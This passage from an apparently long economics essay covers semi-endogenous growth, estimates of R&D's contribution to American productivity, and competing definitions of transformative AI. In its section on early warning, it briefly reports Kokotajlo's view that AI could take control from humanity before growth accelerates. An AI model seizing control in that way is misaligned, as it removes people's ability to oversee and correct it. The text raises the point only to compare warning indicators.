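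Forecasts of steady growth need only the ratio λ/β, which can be estimated from the data more reliably than λ or β separately. In the American figures, research effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.5%, so the ratio is about one third. Each percentage point of growth in research effort therefore accompanied about a third of a percentage point of TFP growth.

### The ability of the added researchers

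Research productivity might also have fallen because later researchers were less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce doing research tripled. They attribute the fall mainly to the expansion of universities, which brought in students who would not previously have gone.

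Ability is hard to observe, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. In a survey that followed graduates over time, people who moved out of research earned less than the researchers who stayed. If people who change jobs resemble those who only just chose research, the people who join as the profession expands are less able than the average researcher and lower the average. Researchers' pay also became more varied after 1960, as one would expect if the profession had taken in a wider range of people. Such survey data go back only to the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades depends more on the model.

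Bloom and colleagues had tried to allow for differences in ability by measuring research effort from R&D spending, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to it. But they recognised that dividing this spending by average graduate pay could exaggerate the growth of research effort. If universities admit less able students over time, the average graduate's pay rises more slowly than the pay of a graduate of fixed ability.

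Correcting for the fall in researchers' average ability raises λ/β considerably. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 2.6% a year while their average ability falls by 1.2% a year, about the pace that Ekerdt and Wu estimate. Effective research effort then grows by only 1.4% a year, so each percentage point of that growth must have produced nearly twice as much progress as the headcount suggests. Ekerdt and Wu find that long-run growth should be 1.85 times as high as earlier estimates implied, which would raise a λ/β of one third to about three fifths. The fall in ability should stop once the share of people in research stops rising, but the effect of β continues as long as technology advances.

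In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add more direct evidence. They compare two surveys of young Americans, one from 1979 and one that began in 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also attracted over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that the patent results have other explanations. For instance, new inventors may now have more to learn before they can do their best work, which would be a case of ideas getting harder to find.

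Some estimates are higher still. Jones cites studies of European migration to the United States before 1920 and of the settlement of Germans from the east in West Germany after the Second World War. They imply that a 1% larger population eventually raises output per person by 0.7% to 1.3%, whereas he assumes a third of a percent. He suggests that the higher figures may partly reflect economic activity moving between regions, which would cancel out for a whole country. He notes that economists have done remarkably little to measure this number, given how much depends on it.

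### Why American growth might slow down

If β is greater than 0, growth in the long run depends on how fast research effort can grow. The share of people who do research can rise for a time but cannot exceed 100%, so in the end research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Yet population growth explains little of the growth that Americans have actually experienced. Jones divides the rise in output per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year, as follows:

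| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |

Education added about half a percent a year, because average schooling rose by almost one year per decade during the twentieth century and a year of school raises a worker's pay by 5–7%. The share of people in work rose mainly because more women took jobs. The figure for talent, which Jones calls very uncertain, comes from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. That discrimination had kept many people out of the work they were best at.

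He obtained the last two figures by assumption and subtraction. The other sources leave one percentage point of growth for new ideas. He assumes that λ/β is one third and the workforce grows by 1% a year, so population growth accounts for 0.33 points, and he attributes the remaining 0.67 to the rising share of people in research. If λ/β were three fifths, population growth would account for 0.6 points and the rising share only 0.4.

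Jones expects growth to slow because every source except population growth must eventually run out. People cannot spend their whole lives at school, and the allocation of talent cannot improve once it is perfect. Output per person would then grow by only 0.3% a year, or 0.6% with the higher ratio. Some of this slowing has already begun. Americans' years of schooling have levelled off since the 1990s, and growth in the number of American researchers fell from 3.4% a year before 2003 to 2.1% a year afterwards.

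Population growth may end too, since women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. Suppose research effort shrank by 1% a year and technology initially grew by 1% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, Jones's formula implies that technology would level off about 59% above its starting point, even though people could still use every idea already found.

Jones does not claim to know when the slowdown will come, but he thinks the other sources could last another 50 or even 100 years. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. China and India have educated only part of their potential talent, and in 2016 women made up less than 12% of American inventors. With λ/β at one third, tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise output per person by about 44%, and having seven times as many would raise it by 91%. Either increase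 would support growth for decades, but neither could be repeated indefinitely.

### What machines that do research would change

In this theory, the number of people available to do research limits growth. If AI systems can do a researcher's work, research effort can grow much faster than the population, or keep growing while the population shrinks. Better schooling cannot achieve this, because twenty years of education makes a researcher more productive by a fixed amount, while steady growth needs research effort that keeps multiplying.

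The size of the effect depends on whether AI raises research effort once or keeps raising it. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten once, after which effort grows by 3% a year as before. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology growth would jump from 1% to 10% a year, then fall halfway back to 1% in about three years. Technology would eventually be 2.2 times as advanced as it would have been without AI, or about four times if λ/β is three fifths. To keep technology growing at 10% a year, research effort would have to grow by 30% a year. This might be possible if firms could use part of their growing output to replace researchers with capital.

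The initial jump would probably be smaller than this. Bloom and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate more of one another's work when their number rises suddenly than when it rises over decades, so λ would be lower in the short run. Duplication seems especially likely if millions of AI researchers are added suddenly and many are copies of the same model. The calculation also assumes that research requires no input other than researchers.

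AI could greatly increase the results per human researcher while research productivity in the economists' sense keeps falling. Suppose AI lets each scientist complete ten times as many experiments. Output per scientist rises tenfold, but so does research effort, which includes the work done by AI. If technology also grows ten times as fast, research productivity is at first unchanged. It then falls as technology advances, and with β at 3 it will be an eighth of its starting level once technology has doubled.

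Software now does work that chip designers once did by hand, yet research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. Jones points out that computers, lasers and DNA sequencers have automated parts of research over the past century without raising American growth, although growth might have slowed without them. If the Department of Energy counts results per scientist, it could therefore meet its goal of doubling the productivity of American science even as ideas continue to get harder to find.

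Economists could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that research productivity had risen sharply when ideas were no easier to find. If they measure research effort by dividing research spending by wages, an AI system that does the work of a thousand researchers for the price of one counts as a single researcher. Counting AI's work by the human hours it replaces would avoid this, but economists would still have to decide how to count experiments that no human team would have thought worth the time.

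## How much technical progress comes from formal research

In the idea production function, research effort is the only source of technical progress, but firms also become more productive without any formal R&D. By the available estimates, formal R&D accounts for about half of TFP growth in the United States since the late 1980s. Its share of the growth in output per hour is between a fifth and two fifths, depending mainly on whether one includes the investment that research makes profitable.

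### R&D and the other sources of TFP growth

American statisticians divide formal R&D into three types (Fieldhouse and Mertens, *The Returns to Government R&D*, 2023). Basic research seeks to understand how something works, such as how yeast digests sugar. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a practical purpose, such as finding the genes that make some strains of yeast faster. Development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product, for example by testing a new strain in factory tanks. American companies spend about seven times as much on development as on basic research, so most of their R&D is closer to engineering than to science.

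TFP can also rise through learning by doing, or improvement through practice. Kenneth Arrow, who brought the idea into growth theory in 1962, cited the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without significant new investment.

Better management also raises TFP in the bakery town if the manager changes the shifts so that the ovens never stand idle. Diffusion, the spread of a known method, raises TFP if a second bakery copies the first one's overnight dough. Better allocation raises it too, as when farmworkers take jobs in more productive factories. None of these changes would appear in statistics on R&D spending.

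### The low estimate

Erdil and Barnett's estimate in the Epoch AI article combines two figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that R&D paid for by companies added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. Fieldhouse and Mertens attributed about a quarter of TFP growth to government R&D, which is another 0.2 points, since TFP grew by 0.8% a year. The total is 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and 21% of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour.

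The Bureau obtains its figure from a simple formula:

contribution of R&D = rate of return × increase in the R&D stock / previous year's output

The R&D stock is past research spending minus an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, the stock grew by $71 billion in 2019, from $2,677 billion to $2,748 billion. At a return of 30%, that increase adds $21 billion, or about 0.15%, to annual output.

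The 30% is an assumption based on earlier studies of firms, industries and individual projects. It covers only spillovers, the benefits that research brings to firms other than the one that paid for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives the example of a drug company that studies a competitor's new product and develops a better treatment. The Bureau leaves out what the company that made the original drug earns, because that company's researchers and laboratories already count as labour and capital.

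The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a much lower figure for public R&D. It assumes a return of 10%, partly because much government and university research does not aim at economic growth or produces benefits, such as better health, that output statistics miss. *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* estimates that, on this assumption, public research added 0.05 points a year to productivity growth in the whole economy between 1987 and 2016. Using that estimate would reduce Erdil and Barnett's total from 0.4 points to about 0.25. But the Bureau chose 10% largely by judgement, after finding only one broadly relevant study, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the effect from historical data.

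Fieldhouse and Mertens have since lowered their estimate of the share to one fifth for the whole period since the Second World War, in their version of December 2025. The "one quarter" comes from the title of a summary of their first version, *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023), by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. The change hardly affects the calculation, because they also estimate that government R&D added 0.19 points a year in both 1990–2009 and 2010–21. The share is lower partly because they use a different measure of TFP, which grew faster than the Bureau's.

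### How Fieldhouse and Mertens isolate the effect of public research

Governments often change research budgets for reasons that also affect productivity. Congress may spend more during a recession or when a promising technology has already appeared. In either case, productivity might have risen later even without the extra research.

To get around this problem, Fieldhouse and Mertens collected the research budgets that Congress approved between 1947 and 2019 for the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. These five agencies account for about 90% of federal R&D spending. They identified 257 large changes in these budgets and read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They discarded 46 that responded to the short-run state of the economy, such as the extra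 money for health research in the 2009 stimulus. They kept changes made for other reasons, such as the creation of NASA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

They then examined productivity over the 15 years after each change, controlling for earlier trends in productivity and R&D. They also controlled for the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, because investors may spot a promising technology as early as Congress does.

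After an increase in civilian research funding, TFP barely changed for several years and then began to rise. If the increase was large enough to raise the government's R&D capital by 1%, TFP was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. Part of this gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the meantime, and without that part the gain is about 0.11%. Civilian research makes up about half of the government's R&D capital, so a 1% increase in civilian R&D capital alone raises TFP by about 0.06%. If this capital grows by 3% a year, it contributes about 0.18 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

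Estimates of the effect of military research range from −0.13% to 0.20%, with margins of error too wide to show whether the effect is positive. Fieldhouse and Mertens count it as zero in their growth calculation, but they acknowledge that secrecy may delay the benefits of military research beyond 15 years. They also think research during the Second World War may explain some of the fast growth of the 1950s. Their total for government research could therefore be too low.

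The civilian estimate is more stable. Excluding NASA's budgets leaves it at 0.11%, and including every change in civilian funding, whatever its motive, lowers it only to 0.10%. But much of its precision comes from the years around 1960, when the space race brought unusually large changes in funding. If research was more productive then than it is now, the estimate overstates what public research has contributed since the 1980s.

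### The case for a higher figure

Erdil and Barnett's 21% counts only what R&D adds to TFP. R&D's causal share is higher because, as with technical progress in general, a more productive economy also invests more. With a capital share of one third, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually produce 0.6 points of growth in output per hour, which is 32% of the total.

The 21% also leaves out what companies earn from their own research, which the Bureau counts under capital deepening. An index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, implies that this added about 0.13 points a year between 1987 and 2024. Including it raises the contribution of R&D to 0.53 points, or 28% of growth in output per hour. With induced investment as well, the contribution is about 0.76 points, or 40%. (The divisor here is 0.70 instead of two thirds, because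 R&D capital now counts separately from the rest of capital.)

Erdil and Barnett defend their low figure by comparing it with US spending. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and capital deepening contributes about five times as much to growth as the 0.2 points from private R&D. But the companies that invest do not receive the benefits counted in those 0.2 points, so these benefits cannot explain how much companies choose to invest. The comparison should instead use the 0.13 points that companies do receive. Other capital contributes about six times as much as that, which is still close to the ratio of spending, but this comparison does not measure the benefits to everyone else.

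American firms also use foreign discoveries, such as Japanese batteries and German machine tools. Erdil and Barnett's total includes only research that American companies and governments pay for. If foreign research contributed half as much to American TFP growth as domestic research, R&D would account for three quarters of that growth instead of half. This is only an illustration, since neither the Bureau nor Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the foreign contribution.

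Large estimates of the social return to R&D are not always evidence for a higher figure. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022), cited by Fieldhouse and Mertens, put the return on all American R&D at 67% a year. Their basic calculation divides the growth of output per person, 1.8% a year, by the share of output spent on R&D, 2.7%. This assumes that R&D produces all of the growth, so it cannot show how much of the growth R&D produces. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, adds that a calculation covering all R&D cannot show whether government research returns more or less than the average.

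Independent evidence also suggests that the returns are high. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen used changes in federal and state tax breaks to estimate that company R&D returns 55% a year to society as a whole. But the low estimate already implies roughly this return, since the Bureau assumes a return of 30% to other firms, and companies typically earn another 20–30% themselves. Company R&D can have a high return and still contribute modestly to growth because its stock grows each year by an amount equal to only about half a percent of output.

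A more basic objection is that learning and diffusion depend on earlier discoveries. A bakery cannot copy a method that nobody has found, and bakers who keep the same oven will eventually learn all they can about it. If all R&D had stopped in 1987, growth from learning and diffusion might have ended within a few decades. On this view, R&D is responsible for much of the other half of TFP growth.

The effect of R&D on growth also depends on the other sources of progress, since a discovery raises output only after firms adopt it and learn to use it well. When growth needs both discovery and adoption, stopping either would eliminate most of it, so nearly 100% of growth could be attributed to each. A high causal share for R&D therefore does not make the other sources unimportant. Erdil and Barnett point out that TFP also varies between places and periods for many reasons besides R&D. Poor countries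 have access to much of the same published science as rich ones but produce far less from the same inputs.

Even if R&D caused all TFP growth, a small increase in R&D might not add much output. Erdil and Barnett note that the parameters in Bloom and colleagues imply that 1% more R&D eventually raises output by about 0.3%, about as much as 1% more capital and half as much as 1% more labour. This small effect can still explain a large share of past growth, because American research effort grew by 4.3% a year. The 0.3% figure is more useful than any share of past growth for predicting what AI researchers would add, although it depends on the assumption that all TFP growth comes from R&D.

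### From research to inventions, and from inventions to growth

R&D raises output in two steps. Researchers invent something, and firms then turn the invention into growth. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort directly with growth, so their results cannot show which step has become harder. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines each step separately. It uses confidential census records on almost all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, matched to their patents.

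For the first step, Fort and colleagues compared patents with inflation-adjusted R&D spending. Spending roughly tripled, but patents per dollar still rose by about half. Among listed companies, patents per dollar fell, which may explain why earlier studies of such companies were more pessimistic. Listed companies' share of American patents declined from 63% to 55% over the period. They also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures rose per dollar of R&D, even among listed companies.

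The effect of extra R&D spending within a firm also grew. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10% later obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, such a firm obtained about 4.6% more.

The second step did not weaken either. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points.

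The growth common to all patenting firms, after allowing for their patents, size and age, did decline. It rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its late-1970s level. Between 2007 and 2012, for example, patenting firms' total sales fell by 6%, although their new patents alone predicted a rise of 2%.

These results are correlations, and patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in inventiveness. Fort and colleagues respond that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened. However, in one of their own tests, the average number of patents per firm fell over time after allowing for R&D spending. Only two of 18 such tests showed a clear decline, but the test above uses the most conventional measures of research and invention.

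The findings also conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the title suggests. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, so they would count a constant number of patents per researcher as falling research productivity, like the wheat breeders' constant bushel a year. Fort and colleagues accept that more R&D predicts more patents without guaranteeing faster growth in the stock of patents, but reply that the national stock did grow faster over the period. However, R&D spending tripled, so the stock's growth rate per unit of research may still have fallen.

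The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws on this work to warn that if a shortage of ideas is not what holds growth back, millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom. It suggests three possible obstacles: new methods may spread more slowly from leading firms to others, slower workforce growth may have reduced the number of new companies, and large firms may use political connections to keep competitors out. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

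Whether AI researchers would help less depends on which obstacle is responsible. If the workforce is growing more slowly, output grows more slowly too, but an additional invention could still add as much to output as before, so AI researchers would remain just as useful. If new methods are spreading more slowly, an invention might help its owner as much as ever but do less for other firms, and more AI researchers would then add less to national output. Fort and colleagues could not measure these benefits to other firms directly, because their method includes them in the common part of growth, which declined. They suggest weaker spillovers as one possible reason for the decline. If they are right, the consequences are serious, because the Bureau's 0.2 points for private R&D consist entirely of spillovers.

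### A defensible range

The estimates for the United States since the late 1980s differ mainly in what they credit to research:

| What the estimate credits to research | Percentage points a year | Share of growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from private R&D, and public R&D at the Bureau's assumed return | 0.25 | 13% |
| Spillovers from private R&D, and public R&D as estimated by Fieldhouse and Mertens | 0.4 | 21% |
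| The same, plus what companies earn from their own R&D | 0.53 | 28% |
| The same, plus the investment that R&D induces | 0.76 | 40% |
| All TFP growth, plus the investment it induces | 1.2 | 63% |

For formal American R&D, a range of 21% to 40% is defensible. The lower end counts only its direct effect on TFP, and the upper end counts its private returns and the investment that follows. The 13% figure depends on a return to public research that looks too low given Fieldhouse and Mertens's evidence. Counting foreign research would raise all the figures except the last by an unknown amount.

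The 63% figure depends on the broad definition of research, which includes anyone who finds or copies a better way of working. If research means only formal R&D, the second premise holds for roughly half of TFP growth.

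## Three ways to define transformative AI

Transformative AI can be defined by its research abilities, by the work it can take over, or by the growth it produces. The first definition seems natural if AI matters mainly because of research, but economists and forecasters have also used the other two. A system can meet one definition and fail the others, so people who agree on every fact about it can still disagree about whether it is transformative.

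### Karnofsky's definitions

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. He began by choosing the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the developments that had mattered most in history. In his view, both came largely from the discovery and spread of new technologies and ideas. His account therefore already contained a version of the growth argument's first premise, applied to these two transitions instead of to yearly growth.

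His rough definition is AI that precipitates a transition at least as large as those two. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

1. It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
2. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
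3. It takes the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The research condition depends on what AI could do alone, even if people would get faster results by working with it. Karnofsky included the word "unaided" to exclude the software that scientists were already using. He acknowledged that the detailed definition was far from precise and that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, AI might be able to do most jobs, but employers might be forbidden to use it. Still, he thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one.

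Many readers imagined a much smaller change than he intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser blamed this misunderstanding on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

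Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) concentrated on the research route. It described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many specialised ones, some writing papers and others designing manufacturing processes. Karnofsky preferred this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

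Karnofsky reasons that human minds are the scarce input to innovation. Computers already help with research but cannot do all of it, so progress still depends on a human population that grows slowly. With PASTA, new ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This reasoning combines the argument's third and fourth premises and fits semi-endogenous growth theory.

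However, PASTA cannot be evidence for the growth argument. If "transformative" means "able to automate research", then by definition people should judge transformative AI by its research abilities. That conclusion is informative only if "transformative" refers to a large change in the economy or in people's lives. In that case, PASTA is a prediction about what would cause the change.

### Growth thresholds

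A second kind of definition sets a minimum rate of economic growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Davidson credits the idea of defining transformative AI by growth to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who set the threshold at roughly 20–30%.

Growth of 30% a year would be about ten times the present rate. According to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year it would double every two to three years. The growth rate has increased tenfold before, rising from 0.03% to 0.3% over thousands of years and then to 3% over a few hundred. These precedents show that growth rates can change enormously, but the case that AI would cause another tenfold rise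 depends on models of how AI would replace workers and researchers.

Tamay Besiroglu, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, uses a different threshold, requiring growth at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. After ten years of 30% annual growth, the economy would be almost 14 times as large.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires AI to raise TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical rate. American TFP has grown by about 0.9% a year since 1987, so the threshold would be 2.7% to 4.5%. With a capital share of one third, output per hour would grow by about 4% to 7% a year once investment had caught up. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far below 30%.

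### Capital that can replace labour

Economists can also define transformative AI by how well machines replace workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) applies the term to AI that lets capital substitute for labour closely enough to drive growth on its own.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is currently no higher than one, so adding capital alone cannot sustain growth. If it rose well above one, a shortage of workers would no longer stop growth.

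Suppose 100 robots could do all the work in the bakery town, including making more robots, and produced enough each year to pay for 50 new ones. If their owners reinvested a fifth of this output, they would add ten robots in the first year. If the robots didn't wear out, their number and the town's output would then grow by 10% a year, even if nobody had a new idea.

This definition resembles Karnofsky's second condition, since both are about AI replacing workers. But Karnofsky's condition requires AI to do a fixed share of the work, while Trammell and Korinek's definition depends on whether the remaining human work still limits output. Neither mentions research, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

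Their condition also depends on cost. If engineers could build machines to do all work, but the machines were very expensive, firms would keep hiring people until rising wages made the machines worth buying. The economy could therefore cross the threshold without any improvement in the machines, perhaps long after engineers first showed they could be built.

### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers in cases where research, work and growth do not go together:

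| Case | Research condition of 2016 | PASTA | Over half of world wages | Capital drives growth alone | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves famous theorems, but output barely moves | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI does just over half of paid work and invents nothing | No | No | Yes | Only if human work stops limiting output | Probably not |
| AI cures many diseases, with little effect on measured output | Possibly | Only if it can automate research in general | No | No | No |
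| AI can automate research, but people keep it from use | Not yet | Yes | No | No | No |

AI has already proved famous theorems, so the first case is only partly hypothetical. Proving theorems is a small part of science, and mathematicians earn a tiny share of world wages. PASTA would also have to plan experiments and turn the results into products. A proof could help produce a transformative technology, but the research condition requires AI to be able to do the rest of the development too. A theorem-proving system might still meet Altman's test for AGI, which is a significant increase in the rate of scientific discovery.

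In the second case, AI meets the wage condition as long as it costs about the same as the workers it replaces. Its effect on growth depends on the work that people still do. Suppose production needs the automated and human halves of the work in fixed proportions. Everyone could then move to the human half, which would double that work and, if capital kept up, roughly double output. Spread over 20 years, this would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, far too little to reach 30%. Growth would then slow again, because capital could not drive growth on its own while human work was still scarce.

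However, 3.5 points is about four times the recent rate of American TFP growth, so the same AI might meet Brynjolfsson and colleagues' lower threshold if most of the gain counted as TFP. Karnofsky would probably doubt that this case could last, because he expects AI with such broad abilities to surpass people in some fields and so meet his other conditions too.

The third case shows why he did not require AI to match people at everything. He said he wanted to include AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science while remaining limited elsewhere. Such a medical system would meet the research condition if it could develop the cures without human scientists and if people came to regard the result as comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It would not count as PASTA unless it could also do research in other fields. It would also not meet a growth threshold, and output per person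 might even fall if many of the people it saved were retired.

In the fourth case, a government confines a capable AI system to a secure building and forbids anyone to use its results. The system counts as PASTA because that definition depends only on ability. It does not yet meet the 2016 research condition, which requires a technology that eventually drives a transition. If human scientists later developed such a technology themselves, and the confined system could have done the same, historians could conclude that the system had met the condition all along.

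Only the simplest form of the growth definition rules out the confined system. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes a version from Cotra that requires a tenfold acceleration in growth, on the assumption that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. The confined system could qualify under this version. But economists could not determine whether it did from growth statistics, because they would have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown if people had used the system.

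### Why the definitions remain vague

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution does not exclude much by itself. At 3% a year, the world economy grows more than tenfold in 80 years, several times as much as it grew between 1760 and 1840. Someone could therefore argue that computers have already helped bring about a comparable transition. Muehlhauser's chart makes the intended scale clearer but does not provide a threshold.

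PASTA has a similar problem because its definition does not require any minimum increase in the speed of science. If AI took over research one task at a time over 50 years, it could end up doing all of it while discoveries continued at a familiar pace. Karnofsky expects PASTA to accelerate science dramatically, but that is a prediction, not part of the definition.

Definitions based on a share of tasks depend on which year's tasks they count. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that machines have probably automated more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800, yet most adults still work because new tasks replaced the old ones. Karnofsky fixes the list by using the jobs of 2016. But if automation is slow enough, machines could eventually take over most of those jobs without a sudden break in economic history.

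Growth thresholds also leave room for dispute, although they look more precise. A boom usually has several causes, so economists might disagree about how much of it AI had produced. A more serious problem is that growth statistics might not capture the change at all.

### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces for sale, plus government services. It counts a hospital's output, but not the extra years a patient lives after a cure. It also omits most of the benefit of free goods, such as online maps. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz warn that official figures could miss much of AI's effect because they leave out most of this benefit and overlook improvements in personalised services.

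Statisticians could correct some of this. Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, propose a measure that includes the benefits of new and free goods, which they estimate through experiments in which people make choices with real consequences. They have applied the method to Facebook and smartphone cameras. The size of the gap is uncertain, however. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) accepts that GDP growth could fall far short of 30% during a rapid transformation, but argues that statistical agencies should be able to measure AI's gains at least as well as they measure the economy now. On this view, measurement problems make forecasts of GDP growth less certain but do not make explosive growth in measured GDP unlikely.

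Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, regards free goods and health as fixable problems, but identifies a deeper one in how statisticians combine goods. Growth in real consumption is the average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by spending on each. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. Once people divide their spending equally between the two, measured growth is 3%. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and growth falls towards 1%. Real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet, even though people have just as much food and also have music.

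Trammell argues that GDP isn't a good way to compare possible futures in which people invent different things, even though richer countries are usually better places to live and GDP and living standards have risen together over long periods. AI could produce many new goods whose output grows more slowly than that of the old ones, so life could improve enormously while measured growth hardly changed. He gives about even odds that GDP growth will never exceed ten times its current rate, roughly the usual threshold for transformative AI, although he thinks people will probably automate everything eventually.

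### Using the value of life

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose measuring living standards by how much people will pay to stay alive. Suppose each of 10,000 workers gives up $1,370 a year for a safer job, and the change prevents one death a year among them. Together they pay $13.7 million to save one life. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024.

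People may pay more for safety because their remaining years have become better or longer. They may also pay more because they are richer and an extra dollar matters less to them. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones use the interest rate. Someone who is willing to save at a high interest rate, but no more than they already do, must expect a future dollar to be worth less to them than a dollar today. After allowing for impatience, the fall in a dollar's value can therefore be read from the interest rate:

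growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

In an early version of their estimates for the United States, Trammell and Jones found that the value of a statistical life grew 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024, in current dollars. With impatience at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime well-being grew 2.3% a year, or nearly sevenfold over the period. The later paper's summary reports a more than fivefold rise, compared with roughly a doubling under the conventional method, which assumes a fixed relation between consumption and well-being.

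This measure would register a cure for cancer or a useful free service, as long as it made people value their remaining lives more. But the results are very sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate were four percentage points above the return on short-term government debt, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. The early version implies that well-being fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, but Trammell warns in *Utility Growth and the VSL* against reading much into that comparison, because the estimates up to 1980 use a consistent method for young men, while the recent government figure covers everyone and rests on different methods. He adds that people may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to their quality of life, such as a loss of religious belief.

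For now, the value of life is more useful for judging a transformation decades later than for detecting one as it begins. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes estimated growth in well-being by one point a year, about half the annual growth that Trammell and Jones found for the period since 1940.

### Checking a definition before growth arrives

The best defence of a research-based definition is that people can check it early. A government that wants to prepare for transformative AI gains little from a test that gives a result only after the economy has changed. Growth of 30% takes at least a year to confirm, and Besiroglu's version takes a decade. Kokotajlo thinks AI could take control from humanity before GDP growth accelerates, in which case a growth threshold would give no warning.

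PASTA is easier to check in advance than the 2016 research condition, which depends on what technologies people later credit with a transition. Evaluators could give AI systems complete research projects, from choosing a question to producing a working product, and record where people had to step in. They could also measure how many hours of human work each project still needed, which would show progress before full automation.

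An early test can also give a false alarm. AI might be able to carry out every research project, while slow experiments, regulation or a lack of customers kept the discoveries from changing the economy. PASTA is a good warning sign only if the growth argument's fifth premise, that no other input will hold progress back for long, is roughly true.

Tests of ordinary work would give an equally early warning. Evaluators can check whether AI can do an accountant's or a warehouse worker's job at a competitive cost long before firms replace most of their staff. The need for early warning is therefore a reason to define transformative AI by its abilities instead of its effect on growth, but not a reason to choose research over other kinds of work as the test.

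## What happens to growth if research is automated

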